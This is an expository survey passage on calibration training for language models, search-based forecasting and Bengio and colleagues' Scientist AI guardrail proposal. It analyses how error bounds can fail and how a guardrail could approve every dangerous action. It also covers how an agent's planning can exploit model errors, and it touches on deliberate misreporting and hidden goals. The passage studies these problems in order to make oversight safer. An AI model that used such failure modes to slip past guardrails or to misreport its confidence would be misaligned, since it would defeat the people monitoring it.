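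In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give three diagnoses for each medical case, and several diagnoses could count as correct. On average, 0.77 of the three were right, compared with 0.65 when a model trained with ordinary RLCR answered three separate times. The new method also used fewer tokens per case, 510 compared with 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. This may be because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers. On programming tasks, the new method's first answer was right more often than ordinary RLCR's, 48% of the time compared with 27%.

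### Finding evidence and reporting it

A forecaster of real events also has to look for evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search a news archive and then give a probability for each possible outcome. They divide its avoidable expected loss into two parts:

- The *information gap* is the score divergence between the best forecast from all the news available on that date and the best forecast from the articles the model found.
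- The *reporting gap* is the score divergence between the best forecast from those articles and the forecast the model reported.

For example, suppose the full archive would support a probability of 0.8 or 0.4, and the articles the model found make these equally likely. The best forecast from the articles is then 0.6, and the information gap under the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 0.7, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and its expected loss is 0.05 higher than with a perfect search and a perfect report.

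The best forecast from the articles is an exact posterior that the model can't compute. The reporting gap therefore combines approximation error with any deliberate misreporting, and its size doesn't show how much comes from each.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all from after the model's release. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, and each forecast received its own Brier score. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The crowd's forecasts were still better, with an average log loss 0.40 lower than the trained model's.

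To measure the two gaps separately, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave each set to several models that could not search. Every model forecast better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version was better by about 0.06, so better reporting accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement. The trained version was also better by 0.035 when neither saw any articles, so much of its progress may have come from more sensible starting probabilities.

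The way standard GRPO normalizes rewards can undo the incentive that a proper score provides. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division pushes models toward overconfidence even when the reward is proper. Damani and colleagues omit the division, as do Tan and colleagues.

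Ye and colleagues show how dividing by the spread of the losses changes the target. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a large group of responses gives forecasts close to 0.7. Their Brier losses vary less if the event happens than if it doesn't, because the loss changes more slowly when forecasts are closer to the outcome. Dividing by the smaller spread gives more weight to the cases in which the event happens, and by their formula the algorithm then pushes the forecasts toward about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target moves to about 0.93.

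With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. Leaving it out significantly improved both the Brier and log scores but did not significantly change how often the outcome rated most likely occurred, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Does a calibrated report match a belief?

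Wang and colleagues point out that a model can reach zero calibration error without ever varying its confidence, like the forecaster that reports a 0.3 chance of rain every day. Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar questions come close to this. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.49 before training to 0.20, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

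RL-ARC, the method that Lee and Lee propose, reduced the error further, to 0.16, with a reward that is not proper. The model states a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. On top of RLCR's reward, a right answer with confidence c loses a multiple of (c − r)², and a wrong one loses a multiple of r². If both multiples equal λ, the best confidence in an answer that is right with probability p is

c = p/(1 + λp(1 − p)).

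With λ = 1 and p = 0.7, this is 0.58. A model that had fully learned this reward would therefore understate its confidence. That can improve calibration on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, even if the model gets no better at telling which answers are right. The 54% figure stayed the same under RL-ARC.

A network can also be well calibrated about another model's answers. Damani and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read a model's responses and predict whether they were right, without access to that model's beliefs. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and 0.10 on mathematics, the same as for RLCR. RLCR may simply teach a model to predict correctness from its own text.

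On other kinds of question, RLCR had slightly lower errors than the best separate network (0.21 against 0.24, and 0.25 against 0.27). Damani and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that the model may be drawing on the same internal representations it used to find the answer. If so, its report would be closer to a belief.

A model's confidence in whole answers can also be well calibrated when its confidence in individual steps is not. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model gave a confidence for each step of a solution, and the reward scored the product of these numbers against whether the final answer was correct. If a wrong ten-step solution has a confidence of 0.8 in every step, the product is about 0.11. That product is reasonable for a wrong answer, even though 0.8 may be far too high for the faulty steps. After training, the calibration error was 0.17 for whole answers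 and 0.31 for individual steps.

Damani and colleagues also added up the confidences that a model gave to different answers to the same question, when only one could be right. The RLCR model's totals were about 1 on HotpotQA but often more than 1 on unfamiliar questions, where those confidences can't all have been accurate reports of one coherent belief.

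## Can a predictor that only approximates the Bayesian posterior be trusted as honest?

Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence doesn't ensure that its answers are consistent with one another. A developer could instead train a network to approximate the exact posterior for a chosen prior and body of data. The Scientist AI proposal would do this without ever rewarding the network for the effects of its answers. That removes an important incentive to give dishonest answers, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in rare situations, including those where a mistake would do the most harm.

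### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues worry that AI systems trained to pursue goals or imitate people will acquire goals that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) therefore proposes a system that only explains and predicts. Its world model generates theories and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. A second network, the inference machine, answers questions by using amortized inference to average over those theories. A developer could use the system as a *guardrail* that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

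Averaging over theories matters because data often fit more than one. If two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other, the right estimate is 10%. Ordinary training may produce a predictor that relies on only one theory and outputs 0% or 20%.

The network has to be trained to approximate the exact posterior without access to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest objectives that, like the variational one, leave out the intractable total. The loss reaches zero only when the network's probabilities equal the exact ones. Training can use examples simulated from the world model, so more computing can improve the network even without more real data. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

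*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal by requiring an objective that is zero at the exact posterior and positive everywhere else. Like strict propriety, this requirement identifies the best answer but doesn't show how close a real network will get to it.

They call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers should depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory it can consider, and never on the effects those answers would have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the prior is bad, there are too few data or the computation is too short.

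A predictor can be non-strategic without being calibrated, like the variational method that gave 1% to a 16% event. Removing rewards for consequences helps make a predictor non-strategic, but calibration depends on how good the approximation is.

The training data also have to separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so, and the predictor must give its own probability that the Earth is flat. Without this distinction, the predictor might learn to repeat what people say.

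One objection is that most text consists of claims, so the predictor would get little practice in judging facts. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever a text asserts something, the truth of that assertion must be one of the hidden variables the system uses to explain the text. This gives the system practice on facts that nobody observed directly. They assume, subject to experimental testing, that the system will learn the intended meaning of such statements.

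### Training without a stake in the outcome

The proposal also requires *consequence-invariant training*. The training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the actual or expected effects of people using the answers. A company would break this rule if it tested two equally accurate versions and kept the one whose forecasts led customers to spend more. Under this rule, the predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

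A mathematical version of the rule uses symmetry. In a simple example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. If the prior is symmetric between left and right, the rule requires that swapping them not change how training treats a predictor. Training then can't favour a predictor that steers the marker to +10 over its mirror image, which steers it to −10. But the rule doesn't prevent training from favouring a predictor that steers the marker toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

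Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior respects every symmetry of this kind. They don't require the same of a partly trained predictor, because its errors may be lopsided. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

Some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank failing would keep depositors calm, so that the chance really was 5%, while publishing 90% would start a run that raised the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. In the proposal, the software around the predictor chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The network then doesn't make the choice, but the published number reflects a goal as well as a belief.

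### Decisions with a safety margin

Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the predictor comes within a small distance of the exact posterior on all but a shrinking share of the questions people will actually ask, and that this distance shrinks toward zero. They don't prove that any existing training method achieves this.

They prove from this assumption that the predictor becomes *epistemically cautious*, meaning that confident mistakes become rare. At one setting of their definition, a confident mistake is a report below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%, or a report above 99% when the posterior is below 98%. Every such mistake is an error of more than one percentage point. The assumption already makes errors of that size rare, so the proof, though valid, adds little to it.

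The same assumption lets an operator make decisions with a margin for error. Suppose the operator wants to allow an action only if its exact probability of harm is below 1%, and the predictor is never off by more than 0.5 percentage points. The operator should then allow only actions with an estimated probability below 0.5%. If the estimate is 0.4%, the exact probability is at most 0.9%, but if the estimate is 0.7%, it could be 1.2%. If the predictor could be off by a full percentage point, no estimate would be low enough and the guardrail would block every action.

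In the formal argument, the error bound holds for most questions, not all. Suppose it fails on one question in a thousand, and the guardrail reviews 100,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The bound could fail on exactly those 100, so the guardrail could approve every dangerous action without violating the guarantee.

An error bound in percentage points also doesn't fit the guardrail in the 2026 paper very well, because that guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.4%, which multiplies the odds by about 40. A predictor with an error of less than 0.5 percentage points could report 0.01% whether or not the answer is released, and the guardrail would then calculate no added risk.

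The operator also has to know the size of the error. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this logical uncertainty *computational uncertainty* and suggested putting a confidence interval around each estimate and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. The 2026 paper leaves measuring this uncertainty to future work, so nobody yet knows how to obtain the 0.5-point figure used in the example.

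A network that approximates the posterior can overlook a whole group of theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look, but no one can be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. If the network misses the theory under which an action is dangerous, its risk estimate will be too low, and its output may not reveal the omission. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have published, which prevents some omissions but not all.

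Another idea is to have the predictor estimate its own accuracy. "The exact posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false once the prior and data are fixed, so the predictor can assign it a probability, much as a logical inductor can. Bengio and colleagues include such statements among those the predictor should eventually get right. Until then, whatever made its first estimate too low may also make it overconfident in that estimate, because the same network produces both answers.

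### Must dangerous errors be coordinated?

In practice, training stops before it converges, so Bengio and colleagues also argue that a partly trained predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They calculate these odds using the exact posterior.

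The argument covers harms that require many mistakes in the same direction. In the paper's example, a chatbot can badly damage its users' mental health only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

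The theorem groups predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share at any level. At every stage of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof only adds up the levels of loss, so the result is only as reassuring as the case that C and R are small.

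The case for a small R is geometric. Suppose a predictor's errors form a vector in a space with a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions. By the paper's formula, the chance that it has more than 2% there is below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

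However, approximation errors are often systematic. The factorized variational method understated the spread of every correlated quantity, so one design choice biased any number of answers in the same direction. A predictor that similarly underestimated slowly accumulating harm could approve all 10,000 replies, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate weakens if harmful errors tend to lie in directions that barely affect the loss, and that no one can compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but they couldn't confirm it by failing to find any.

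The argument also requires that the exact posterior be safe to use behind the guardrail. Small risks can compound, so if each of 1,000 released answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

A network might contain knowledge that never shows in its answers, or might develop a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues respond to these concerns with a component that proposes explanations in plain language. The predictor gives each step of an explanation a probability that feeds into the final answer, and training penalizes steps that don't fit together. A hidden goal would then have to appear in the explanations or cause the kind of coordinated error that the theorem treats as rare. They concede that this only partly solves the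 problem, because some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words.

### Where a small average error can hide

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how unevenly a predictor's errors can be distributed. In their setting, each training sequence comes from one of many sources, called environments, each with a prior weight w. The ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule to average over all the environments. A trained network has a slightly higher expected log loss, and its training error η is the total difference over a whole sequence, in bits.

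They prove that the network's total score divergence from the truth in an environment of weight w is at most about

1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits.

The first term is the cost of working out which environment produced the sequence, and even the ideal predictor may have to pay it. The second comes from the approximation. With a training error of 0.01 bits, the two terms are:

| Weight of the environment | Identifying the environment | Approximation |
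|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.02 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 0.000001 | 20 bits | 10,000 bits |

An approximation can lose 10 bits on an environment with a weight of 0.001. Suppose one environment in a thousand always produces the same sequence of 0s and 1s, and no other environment starts with the same opening. After that opening, the ideal predictor is certain of every later symbol. Suppose a network matches the ideal predictor everywhere except on the next ten symbols, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. It loses one bit on each, or 10 bits in all. Because this happens in only one sequence in a thousand, it adds just 0.01 bits to the training error.

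Li and Teng show that the second term can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers a prior that includes every environment a computer program can simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight and doubles the possible error, and infinitely many environments have errors of this order.

However, the approximation adds at most η to the average divergence when environments are weighted by their training proportions. A benchmark that draws its tasks in those proportions would therefore reveal almost no problem with the network in the example.

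The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to give safety questions some minimum weight. Suppose that weight is 1% and the loss, measured as the squared distance from the exact posterior, averages 0.0001, a typical error of one percentage point. If all of the loss falls on the safety questions, it averages 0.01 there, a typical error of ten points. That error is far too large for a guardrail with a 1% limit on the probability of harm. Within the safety questions, the error may again be concentrated in the rarest ones.

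Developers can reduce the problem by training more on rare but important cases. Increasing a family of tasks from 0.1% to 10% of the training data lowers the second term in the bound on that family's average error from 10 bits to 0.1, provided training still reaches the same overall error. Developers can also measure each category's loss separately and minimize the largest. Both remedies require someone to know in advance which cases matter.

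Li and Teng suggest another remedy, training on the square of the log loss, which needs no such knowledge. This penalizes large losses more heavily, so the approximation term grows with the square root of 1/w instead of 1/w. But the squared log loss isn't a proper score, so a developer who used it to protect rare cases would reward false reports on common ones. For a single event with a probability of 0.9, for example, the report with the lowest expected loss is about 0.71.

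### When an agent chooses which predictions matter

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis from forecasters, which answer whatever questions come up, to agents, whose own choices determine which of their predictions they rely on. If an action is taken only 1% of the time in the training data but the agent always takes it, errors in the model's predictions after that action count 100 times as much for the agent as they did in training.

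The effects of a rare environment and a rarely taken action can multiply. With a training error of 0.01 bits, an environment of weight 0.001 and an action that was taken 1% of the time, the model could replace 1,000 certain predictions with 50/50 guesses. This can happen only if the agent's observations have already identified the environment. If all environments look the same until the prediction, the rarity of the environment doesn't matter, and the approximation adds at most about 1 bit of error.

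Planning can lead an agent to its model's worst error. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices and then either succeeds or fails. Every series has a 50% chance of success except one, which has a 25% chance. The model predicts 75% for that one and is right about the rest. With 20 choices there are about a million possible series, so if the training data come from random choices, this mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training error. But an agent that picks the series with the highest predicted chance of success will always choose the one with the 25% chance.

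The effect resembles reporting the highest of ten noisy runs, except that it can happen without any intent to deceive. It can also undermine guardrails. If a guardrail's error bound has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each version of a plan, an agent that tries 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of including at least one on which the bound fails. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze adversarial questions or the safety of agents built around their predictor.

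Suwandi also proves a reassuring result. For any event, the difference between the model's probability and the ideal predictor's is at most

d + √(0.35cη).

Here d is the chance that the agent enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training data did, and η is again the training error. With c = 100 and d = 0, an error bound of 0.5 percentage points requires a training error below about 0.0000007 bits. If d is 0.5% or more, the formula can't give that bound, however small the training error is.

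Similar margins apply when an agent decides whether to hand control to a human mentor. Suwandi considers an agent that hands over control when its best predicted reward falls to a threshold. Raising the threshold by a bound on the prediction error ensures that the agent hands over control whenever an agent with the ideal model would.

But two agents can agree about when to ask for help and still act differently the rest of the time. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and only action A succeeds in the first and only action B in the second. An agent with the ideal model rates the actions equally and breaks the tie by choosing A. An agent with an approximate model chooses B because a tiny error makes it look slightly better. Both expect to succeed about half the time, which is well above the threshold, so neither asks for help. In the first task, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate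 one always fails. The results are reversed in the second task, so the two agents have the same average success rate over both tasks.
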